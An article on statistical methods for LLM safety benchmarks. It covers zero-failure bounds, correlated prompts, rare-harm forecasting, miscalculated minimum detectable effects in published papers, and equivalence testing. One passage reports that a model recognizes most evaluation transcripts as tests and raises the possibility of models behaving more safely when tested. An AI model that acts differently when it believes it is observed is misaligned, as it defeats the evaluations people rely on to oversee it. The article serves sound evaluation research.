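In the last two rows, one failure changes the odds more than a clean result does, which happens only when the elevated rate is below about ln(1/r)/(2n(1 − r)), or 0.13% here. At higher rates, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. Kaur uses this to argue against dismissing safety benchmarks altogether, since at a 1% rate a clean result shifts the log odds 1.4 times as much as a single failure does.

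If the elevated rate is 1%, zero failures and one failure both favour the acceptable rate, because the elevated rate predicts about five failures in 520 prompts and the acceptable rate about 2.6. With the acceptable rate kept at half the elevated rate, a single failure is evidence of elevated risk only when the elevated rate is below about 0.27%.

One failure can also show that a model is capable of producing a harmful output. A single reproducible set of working instructions for a weapon is enough to prove this, but refusals cannot prove that the model is incapable, however many there are. Kaur warns against comparing the strength of that proof with the strength of the evidence about failure rates from a test with no failures.

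### Rates too low for any benchmark

Rearranging the likelihood ratio gives the number of clean prompts that a given standard of evidence requires. To multiply the odds of elevated risk by τ or less, a team needs about

n = −ln τ / (p(1 − r)).

Halving the odds (τ = 0.5) takes 138 clean prompts at a rate of 1%, but 13,862 at 0.01%. Kaur bases τ on how bad each kind of error is. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds are even, then τ should be 0.01. Meeting that standard takes 915 clean prompts at a rate of 1% and about 92,000 at 0.01%.

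If a team can run at most N prompts, the same formula gives the lowest harm rate at which a benchmark can meet the standard. With N = 100,000, τ = 0.5 and r = 0.5, that rate is about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that for rarer harms, developers should stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

The formula is sound, but the limit of 100,000 is a judgement about cost, and it looks low now that grading can be automated. OpenAI researchers recently analysed 1.3 million conversations for a single study. Setting N to 1.3 million lowers the boundary to about one in a million.

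Tests that separate safe from unsafe models more sharply can also reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose that a team of expert attackers would break an unsafe model in 90% of campaigns and an acceptable one in 10%. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same at a rate of 0.1%. If the attackers would also break the acceptable model 85% of the time, a failed campaign divides the odds by only 1.5, so the strength of the evidence depends on the success rates against both kinds of model. These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, and real ones are hard to get. Estimating the success rate against unsafe models requires a reference model that is known to be unsafe, and few developers report tests on one. Each campaign also counts as only one trial, even if the expert tries 100 prompts,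 each based on the response to the last.

### Prompts that resemble each other

All of these bounds assume independent prompts. If a set contains many versions of the same request, a clean result is less surprising.

Suppose a set of 520 prompts consists of 52 requests, each worded ten ways. If a model always treated the ten wordings alike, the set would amount to 52 prompts, and the upper bound after a result of zero would be 5.6% instead of 0.57%. With a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so the set is equivalent to about 140 independent prompts and the bound is 2.1%.

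Kaur points out that the design effect is a rule about variances and only approximate here. A beta-binomial model, which gives each request its own harm rate drawn from a beta distribution, is more appropriate. For the same correlation, it gives a bound of about 1.3%, so the bound from the design effect is too high, but 1.3% is still more than twice the bound for independent prompts. A test with no harmful responses also gives no information about the correlation, because every response has the same outcome. The team has to get the correlation from other models or earlier tests.

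### Failure rates in tests and in use

An upper bound on the harm rate applies only to prompts like those in the test set. Without an assumption that links those prompts to the ones users send, a benchmark result of zero puts no limit on the harm rate in use. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Adversarial prompts should differ from ordinary ones, though, and the comparison does not show how close the benchmark prompts are to real attacks. No large public collection of real attacks seems to exist.

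*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) compared test results with actual use for four of OpenAI's GPT-5-series models. The test, Challenging Prompts, consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. All four models had a failure rate of 0% on its extremism category. In ChatGPT traffic, their rates of extremist content were 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000 responses, from the first model to the fourth.

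Challenging Prompts often failed to rank models correctly, which a test could do even with the wrong failure rates. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, and the test predicted the direction of the change in seven. Three of the six misses were the ties at 0% for extremism, but in others the test's failure rate moved in the opposite direction to the rate in use. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the failure rate for violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the test, while the rate in use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000.

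Models can also tell many tests from real use. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. If a model behaves more safely when it recognizes a test, the test will underestimate its failure rate in real use.

Williams and colleagues propose having the new model write the next response in recent real conversations, then grading that response. This test predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases. It was right in five cases where Challenging Prompts was wrong and never the reverse (p = 0.06 in McNemar's exact test), though the cases are not independent because they involve the same models and categories. But for GPT-5.4, its forecasts of the rates themselves were no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model, and the worst was too low by a factor of 21. Williams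 and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which developers may be able to fix.

Even with realistic prompts, a simulation can be too small to reveal rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

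Counting failures discards information about how likely each prompt is to draw a harmful response. A prompt that draws one once in 1,000 attempts and a prompt that draws one once in a billion will usually both count as safe. Researchers have recently tried to measure these probabilities for each prompt, or to extrapolate from them to a larger number of prompts.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them. Qwen 2.5 7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 64%, so two models that look equally safe in a single attempt can differ when users try repeatedly.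 Some of the increase may come from grader errors. A grader that wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless responses has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to avoid drawing so many samples. They alter the model's internal activations to make it less safe, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful response by how much less likely the original model is to produce it. If half of the altered model's responses are harmful, and each is 5,000 times less likely under the original, the original's estimated probability of a harmful response is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. Their method used 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling and produced matching estimates.

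The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable grader. The altered model also has to produce the same kinds of harmful response as the original would, or the estimate will usually be too low. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid the last requirement by sampling only from the original model. They periodically shift the sampling budget towards partial responses that seem likely to lead to the rare event.

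Each estimate applies to one exact prompt. The estimated probability of a harmful response from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million for one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but 19% for the most harmful of 25 rewordings.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from a small set of prompts to a much larger one. If Q(n) is the probability of a harmful response that only one prompt in n exceeds, the paper assumes that −ln Q(n) follows a power law in n once n is large. Each tenfold increase in n then divides −ln Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% each have at least a one in a million chance of drawing a harmful response, and the top 0.1% at least one in 10,000. Between these two points, −ln Q(n) falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Two more tenfold increases in n reduce it to 6.1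 and then 4.1, so the worst prompt in 100,000 should draw a harmful response about 1.7% of the time.

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest probabilities in the test set. In experiments on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, they used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. Of these forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 34% were too low. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been far off.

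The power law comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample. It applies only if the probabilities have a suitable distribution and the test set is large enough to reach its tail. Jones and colleagues also assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, an assumption that fails if attackers adapt to the model. To save computation, most of their experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, not of any harmful answer.

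Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast with importance sampling and report that it was reliable, but their check was easy to pass. They randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests into a test set and a set of "unseen" prompts, so for nearly every unseen prompt, the test set contained other rewordings of the same request.

A developer can learn from these forecasts that a failure absent from testing will probably appear among millions of users. The forecasts are much less useful for comparing safety methods, because a tenfold error in either forecast would hide a halved harm rate.

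## Published safety papers: what they report and how to report a minimum detectable effect

Most papers that introduce a language model benchmark compare models without reporting how uncertain the scores are. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in 16.0% of 445 benchmark papers.

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, narrowed these to 522 using keywords and a language model, and had 29 experts choose and review the final 445. A second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, and the average kappa across all the questions was 0.52, so the 16% is approximate. That figure also covers benchmarks on every topic, and only 8.1% of them concerned alignment. Bean and colleagues recommend in their checklist that authors justify their benchmark's statistical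 power, but the 16% combines intervals with tests and includes no separate count of power analyses.

An interval that is meant to apply to all requests of a certain kind also assumes that the prompts resemble a random sample of those requests. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling, and 12.3% relied entirely on datasets that happened to be available. Even a correct standard error for those benchmarks applies to an undefined population.

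### Small test sets and a reanalysis

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, argue that safety papers rarely report uncertainty, although they did not count papers. They list 12 common sets of harmful prompts, with sizes from 40 to 3,528 prompts and a median of 200. If two models disagree on 7% of prompts, as A and B do in the running example, 200 prompts give a minimum detectable effect (MDE) of 5.2 percentage points in a paired comparison. Some papers use subsets of only 40 or 50 prompts. With 40, we would expect the models to disagree on about three prompts, but McNemar's exact test needs at least six disagreements to reach significance.

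To show the consequences, Beyer and colleagues reanalysed a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The original paper claimed that o1 resisted harmful requests better and refused fewer harmless ones. Beyer and colleagues estimated the automated scores from a figure and tested the differences as if each model had answered a different set of prompts. The last column below adds the p values McNemar's exact test could give, depending on how much the two models' failures overlap.

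| Test set | o1 correct | Claude correct | p, separate prompts | p, same prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT (313 harmful), automated grader | 87.5% | 78.9% | 0.004 | 0.01 or less |
| StrongREJECT, human labels | 92% | 90% | 0.38 | about 0.03 to 0.5 |
| XSTest (250 harmless) | 92.8% | 88.8% | 0.12 | 0.002 to 0.18 |

When humans label the responses to harmful requests, the gap between Claude and o1 falls from 8.6 points to 2. This is convincing evidence that most of the gap came from the automated grader marking Claude down more than o1. The p values of 0.38 and 0.12 are less informative because both models answered the same prompts, so a paired test could find either gap significant. Running that test would require the per-prompt results. Beyer and colleagues accept the original paper's overall conclusion, which larger internal test sets also supported.

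They also give reasons for using small test sets. Some attacks need hundreds of thousands of model evaluations per prompt, and 50 prompts are enough to demonstrate a very large effect. As a compromise, they propose that each new benchmark include a small, fixed subset for development, and that papers be required to use the full set for their main claims. This would limit the compute needed for early experiments and stop each team from choosing its own 50 prompts.

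More prompts cannot make a comparison valid if the two rates measure different things. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova and colleagues examine when attack success rates (the share of harmful requests on which an attack works) can be compared, and argue that many published comparisons compare unlike quantities or rest on poor measurements. For example, an attack that works on 1% of attempts has a 45% chance of working at least once in 60 independent attempts. Comparing this 45% with another attack's single-attempt success rate would not show which attack is stronger, even if the intervals were very narrow.

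### An MDE from the wrong formula

A few recent papers report a minimum detectable effect (MDE). *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tests whether AI agents that operate a user's apps reveal private information, for example by including a medical appointment in a status update to a manager. Across 15 agents and 117 scenarios, leak rates ranged from 13.7% to 98.3%. The paper reports an MDE at 80% power of 11.7 percentage points with 117 scenarios and 17.2 percentage points with 50.

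They say that they used a test for two proportions, but their numbers fit a formula for comparing one group with a fixed, known rate. The calculation uses Cohen's h, which measures the difference between two shares p₁ and p₂ as 2 arcsin √p₂ − 2 arcsin √p₁. For two separate groups of n scenarios each, the smallest detectable h is

2.80 × √(2/n).

With 117 scenarios this gives 0.37, but the paper reports 0.26, which is 2.80/√117. From the same starting rate, the correct minimum detectable effects are about 16 percentage points with 117 scenarios and 23 with 50.

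However, the agents all faced the same scenarios, so a paired test would suit the study better. The paired test's MDE would be 11.7 points if two agents disagreed on about 22% of the scenarios, so the published value could be roughly right for two similar agents, though not for the reason given. The published value also assumes that the scenarios are independent, but the 117 scenarios are variations on 28 original requests. If the differences between two agents had a correlation of 0.3 among variations of the same request, the MDE would be about 40% higher.

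The main finding is unaffected, since a difference of more than 80 points is far above any of these values. They matter more for the smaller experiment, in which two agents had to click through the apps themselves. It had 50 scenarios, but most runs hit the step limit before the agent had produced anything to score. The leak rates of 42.9% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 80.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 therefore come from only 14 and 10 runs. The corresponding rates in the main study were 14.0% and 54.5%. With so few runs, the MDE for the increase is about 35 points for Opus and 38 for Sonnet, which is larger than the observed increases of 29 and 25.5 points.

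Goel and Gurevych note the small denominators and call these results suggestive. They also treat comparisons among their three types of failure as descriptive, because the smallest group has only 18 scenarios and an MDE of 26.1 points even by their own formula. Other researchers could report small-sample results just as cautiously.

### Detected biases whose intervals include zero

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched for attributes that change a model's decisions without appearing in its stated reasons. They gave seven models pairs of job, loan or university applications that differed in one attribute, such as the applicant's gender or ability to speak Spanish. They detected 52 such biases, but only 35 of the 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. The other 17 include zero, which normally means p is above 0.05, yet all 52 biases had passed a much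 stricter threshold.

This happens because the two calculations treat the data differently. For detection, Arcuschin and colleagues used McNemar's test, which accounts for the pairing. For the intervals, they used the Agresti–Caffo method, which is meant for two independent groups. It adds one success and one failure to each group to improve coverage in small samples but ignores the covariance between the paired decisions.

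In one of their examples, QwQ-32B accepted applicants with Spanish skills 4.0 percentage points more often across 1,175 pairs of applications. The p value was 0.0000006, yet the published interval of 0.3 to 7.7 points barely excludes zero. That p value corresponds to about 89 discordant pairs, roughly 68 favouring the Spanish speaker and 21 favouring the other applicant. The paired interval would then be about 2.4 to 5.6 points, less than half as wide. The 17 intervals that include zero are therefore not a reason to dismiss the corresponding biases.

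The paper's MDE table has a milder version of the same problem. It correctly uses the stricter significance levels required when testing 30 to 190 attributes per model, and gives an MDE of about 4 to 5 points for typical sample sizes. But the average detected bias was only 3.4 points. The table assumes that 20% of pairs are discordant, but the actual share ranged from 5% to 20%. With the 7.6% in the Spanish example, the MDE falls from 5.4 points to 3.3. Some biases below the MDE will also reach significance by chance, and their sizes will tend to be overestimated. The list of 52 is therefore good evidence that these biases exist, but weaker evidence of their size, and many biases of 1 or 2 points would have gone undetected.

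### An MDE that changes with the estimand

*The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) tests whether emotional stories sway models applying fixed rules, such as approving a loan only above a certain credit score. Chun and Elkins gave eight models nine scenarios with either an emotional story or a neutral text of similar length, and repeated each combination 20 times. The emotional stories changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.4.

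The paper reports a minimum detectable effect (MDE) of 44 points for 20 repeats and 2.2 points for all 14,618 responses pooled. Reporting both is useful because the 44-point MDE shows readers why they shouldn't interpret the result for any single combination of model and scenario. A figure caption gives the pooled MDE as 1.6 points, which would be right if each condition had 14,618 responses, but each had half that number.

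The pooled calculation gives an MDE of 2.2 points by treating the responses as independent draws. That is too high for a claim about these nine scenarios and eight models. Chun and Elkins matched 6,734 pairs of responses, and the decision differed in only 2.9% of them, which gives a paired MDE of about 0.6 points. For a claim about other scenarios of the same kind, the sample size is nine, and 2.2 points could be too low. If the true effect varied between scenarios with a standard deviation of 3 points, the MDE would be about 3.2 points, however often the team repeated each prompt.

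Because 20 repeats have so little power, Chun and Elkins rely mainly on a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are if there is no effect and if there is one. It favours no effect by 18.7 to 1. But the ratio grows almost in proportion to the size of effect that the prior allows, from 6.2 with the narrowest prior they tried to 62.5 with the widest. The pooled interval is simpler evidence and doesn't depend on the prior. Chun and Elkins also report the interval from one regression as plus or minus 5%, but its units are log-odds. At an approval rate of 35%, the interval is only about 1.2 percentage points either way, so the mistake makes the result look less precise than it is.

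### Power calculated from the observed effect

Goel and Gurevych also report "retrospective power" of at least 99.7% for each of their main comparisons, which they calculated from the observed differences. For the two agents that operated the apps themselves, the calculation assumes 50 runs. With the actual numbers of runs and leak rates that exclude refusals on both sides, the same calculation gives about 65% for Opus and 38% for Sonnet.

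Even the corrected figures add nothing to the p values. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, showed that power calculated from the observed effect depends only on the p value. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, let z be the estimate divided by its standard error, ignoring the sign. The observed power is

Φ(z − 1.96) + Φ(−z − 1.96),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The only input is z, which also determines p. The three p values that Beyer and colleagues calculated, 0.004, 0.12 and 0.38, correspond to observed powers of 83%, 34% and 14%.

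Researchers often calculate observed power to defend a null result, reasoning that a powerful study would have found a difference if there were one. Hoenig and Heisey showed that this leads to a contradiction. Suppose two studies have nonsignificant estimates, one 1.8 standard errors from zero and the other 0.3. Observed power is 44% in the first study and 6% in the second, so by this reasoning the first is better evidence of no difference, even though its data fit that hypothesis less well.

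An MDE fixed in advance isn't circular, because it doesn't depend on the observed effect. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* describes its MDE as a design target and warns against reading it as a summary of the finished study's power. The study was designed to detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations of the outcome with 90% power, which a simulation suggested would require 500 people per group.

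That simulation assumed that earlier answers and other background variables would explain half of the variance in people's final opinions. In the finished study, the model explained only 15.6%. The standard error was therefore 0.056 instead of the planned 0.045, and the smallest effect the study could detect with 90% power was about 0.18. The study still found a clear effect of 0.22, with an interval from about 0.11 to 0.33. Because the plan is public, readers can see that the study missed its precision target and why.

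### Whether a confidence interval makes the MDE redundant

Hoenig and Heisey also argue that power calculations offer no further insight once a study has a confidence interval. They are right about interpreting results, because the interval and the MDE are calculated from the same standard error. Anyone can therefore estimate the MDE of a published comparison by multiplying the width of its 95% interval by 0.71. For models A and B, the interval from 1.4 to 6.6 points is 5.2 points wide, so the MDE is about 3.7 points.

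A null result does not rule out every difference larger than the MDE, so an MDE can mislead readers who treat it as an upper limit. Suppose the paired study of 400 requests had found a gap of 2 points, with the same standard error of 1.3. The result would not be significant, and the MDE would be 3.7 points. But the confidence interval would run from −0.6 to 4.6, so a true gap of 4.5 points would still be compatible with the data.

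The planned MDE is useful because the team calculates it before seeing the results, when they can still collect more prompts or drop a comparison that is unlikely to detect a difference. It also records the size of difference they considered worth detecting, so they cannot decide afterwards that whatever they missed was too small to matter. A paper should report both the planned MDE and the interval, and base its conclusions about the size of the difference on the interval.

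### Null results, equivalence and non-inferiority

Papers often report "no significant difference" in their results and then claim "no difference" in their conclusions. Goel and Gurevych compared agents that saw screenshots and a text description of the screen with agents that saw only the text, and found similar leak rates. They correctly say that, with 12 to 22 usable runs per group, the comparison can show only that they detected no difference. With leak rates near 80%, even 22 runs per group would give an interval of about plus or minus 24 percentage points around the difference. But they come close to claiming no difference when they conclude that the leaks come mainly from the amount of content and not from the visual layout, which such a wide interval cannot support.

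To show that two methods perform about equally, a team needs an equivalence test. It first chooses a margin, the largest gap that would not matter in practice. The null hypothesis is that the true gap is at least as large as the margin in either direction. The team usually runs two one-sided tests, one for each direction and each at the 5% level, and claims equivalence only if both are significant. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies within the margin.

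Showing equivalence takes more data than people may expect. If A and B are truly equal and disagree on 7% of prompts, the team needs about 670 prompts for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 3 points. The release check described earlier needs about 480 because it tests only for non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse by more than the margin.

Non-inferiority tests are especially useful for side effects. Many defences lower the harm rate partly by refusing more requests, so a paper may report that refusals of harmless requests did not rise significantly. Suppose that on 250 harmless requests, method B refuses six that A answers, and A refuses three that B answers. McNemar's exact test gives p = 0.51. But the estimated rise is 1.2 points, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 3.2 points, so the data don't rule out a 3-point rise, and B would fail a non-inferiority test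 with that margin.

Researchers have to set the margin before they see the interval, because afterward anyone can choose a margin slightly wider than it. Chun and Elkins used a margin of 3 points, which they justified by the tolerances they found in lending, emergency medicine and grading. Their pooled interval lies well inside it. In a follow-up with immigration cases, emotional stories changed decisions by 0.8 points. That effect was statistically significant but within the margin, so a difference can be real and still too small to matter. Those tolerances don't automatically justify the same margin for harmful responses, though. A 3-point rise might be tolerable for rude replies but would not be for working instructions for a weapon.

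### A null result in a biology laboratory

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work either with help from AI models or with the internet alone. The main outcome was whether a participant completed a core set of tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

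The Agresti–Caffo method suits this trial because the two groups contained different people. It gives an interval from about −9.3 to 6.6 percentage points for the effect of AI on completion. The trial is therefore good evidence against a rise of 10 or 20 points, but it does not rule out that AI help doubles the completion rate, from 6.6% to about 13%. With a baseline of 6.6%, a trial of this size has 80% power only if AI raises completion to about 22%, more than three times the baseline.

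A later analysis by Hong and colleagues pooled results from the individual tasks, which more people completed than completed the whole set. It estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with a slight hindrance or a large benefit. The trial found no large effect on completing the whole set, and it was too small to measure a moderate one. It tested models from mid-2025, so it doesn't rule out larger effects from later models.

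### Low risk and the power to detect high risk

The same question applies to safety assessments that don't rely on a single test. Suppose a developer combines interviews, monitoring and many kinds of test, and concludes that its models pose a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. If its methods would have led to the same conclusion even if the risk were high, the conclusion is almost no evidence that the risk is low.

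Nobody can calculate an MDE for such a combined judgement, but a developer can measure parts of it with positive controls, which are cases where the right answer is known in advance. As a positive control, Chun and Elkins changed the facts of a case so that the correct decision changed. The models responded correctly 82.2% of the time, which showed that they were not giving the same answer regardless of what they read. A developer could also plant known kinds of misbehaviour in test models and report how many its methods catch. The detection rate would apply only to misbehaviour that resembles the planted cases.

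### A model results paragraph

A complete report of the main result for models A and B can fit in one paragraph. The planned MDE below assumes that a pilot led the team to expect 8% of requests to be discordant.

> This study estimates the difference in harm rate between two finished models, A and B, on requests of the kind in the test set. The test set contains 400 separately written requests with no rewordings, so each request is its own cluster. Each model answered every request once, and the same grader labelled all 800 responses. Model A gave harmful responses to 48 requests (12.0%) and model B to 32 (8.0%). B's harm rate was 4.0 percentage points lower (paired 95% interval 1.4 to 6.6). On 22 requests only A's response was harmful, and on 6 only B's was (McNemar's exact test, p = 0.004). Before testing, the team calculated a minimum detectable effect of 3.9 points, for 80% power at the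 5% level. The comparison of A and B was the only one planned. Each method had only one training run, so the result does not show that method B generally produces safer models than method A.

The counts of 22 and 6 take up little space and let readers repeat the test or try a different interval. The first and last sentences limit the claim to the two models the team tested. For a claim about recipes, the paragraph would need to give the number of runs per method, the spread between runs, and an interval that accounts for that spread.

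If the 400 prompts were 40 requests in ten wordings each, the paragraph would have to give both numbers. With the correlation of 0.3 assumed earlier, the interval would become −0.9 to 8.9 points, and the team should have planned for an MDE of about 7 points. If the team had compared five methods with the baseline, it would report all five results and say how it adjusted the significance level.

A null result needs only a few changes. Suppose that only A failed on 16 requests and only B on 12, and that the team had set an equivalence margin of 3 points in advance. The results could then read:

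> B's harm rate was 1.0 percentage point lower (paired 95% interval for the reduction, −1.6 to 3.6). The data are compatible with B's harm rate being up to 3.6 points lower or up to 1.6 points higher. The 95% interval includes zero, and the 90% interval, −1.2 to 3.2, extends beyond the planned margin of 3 points, so the study shows neither a difference nor equivalence.
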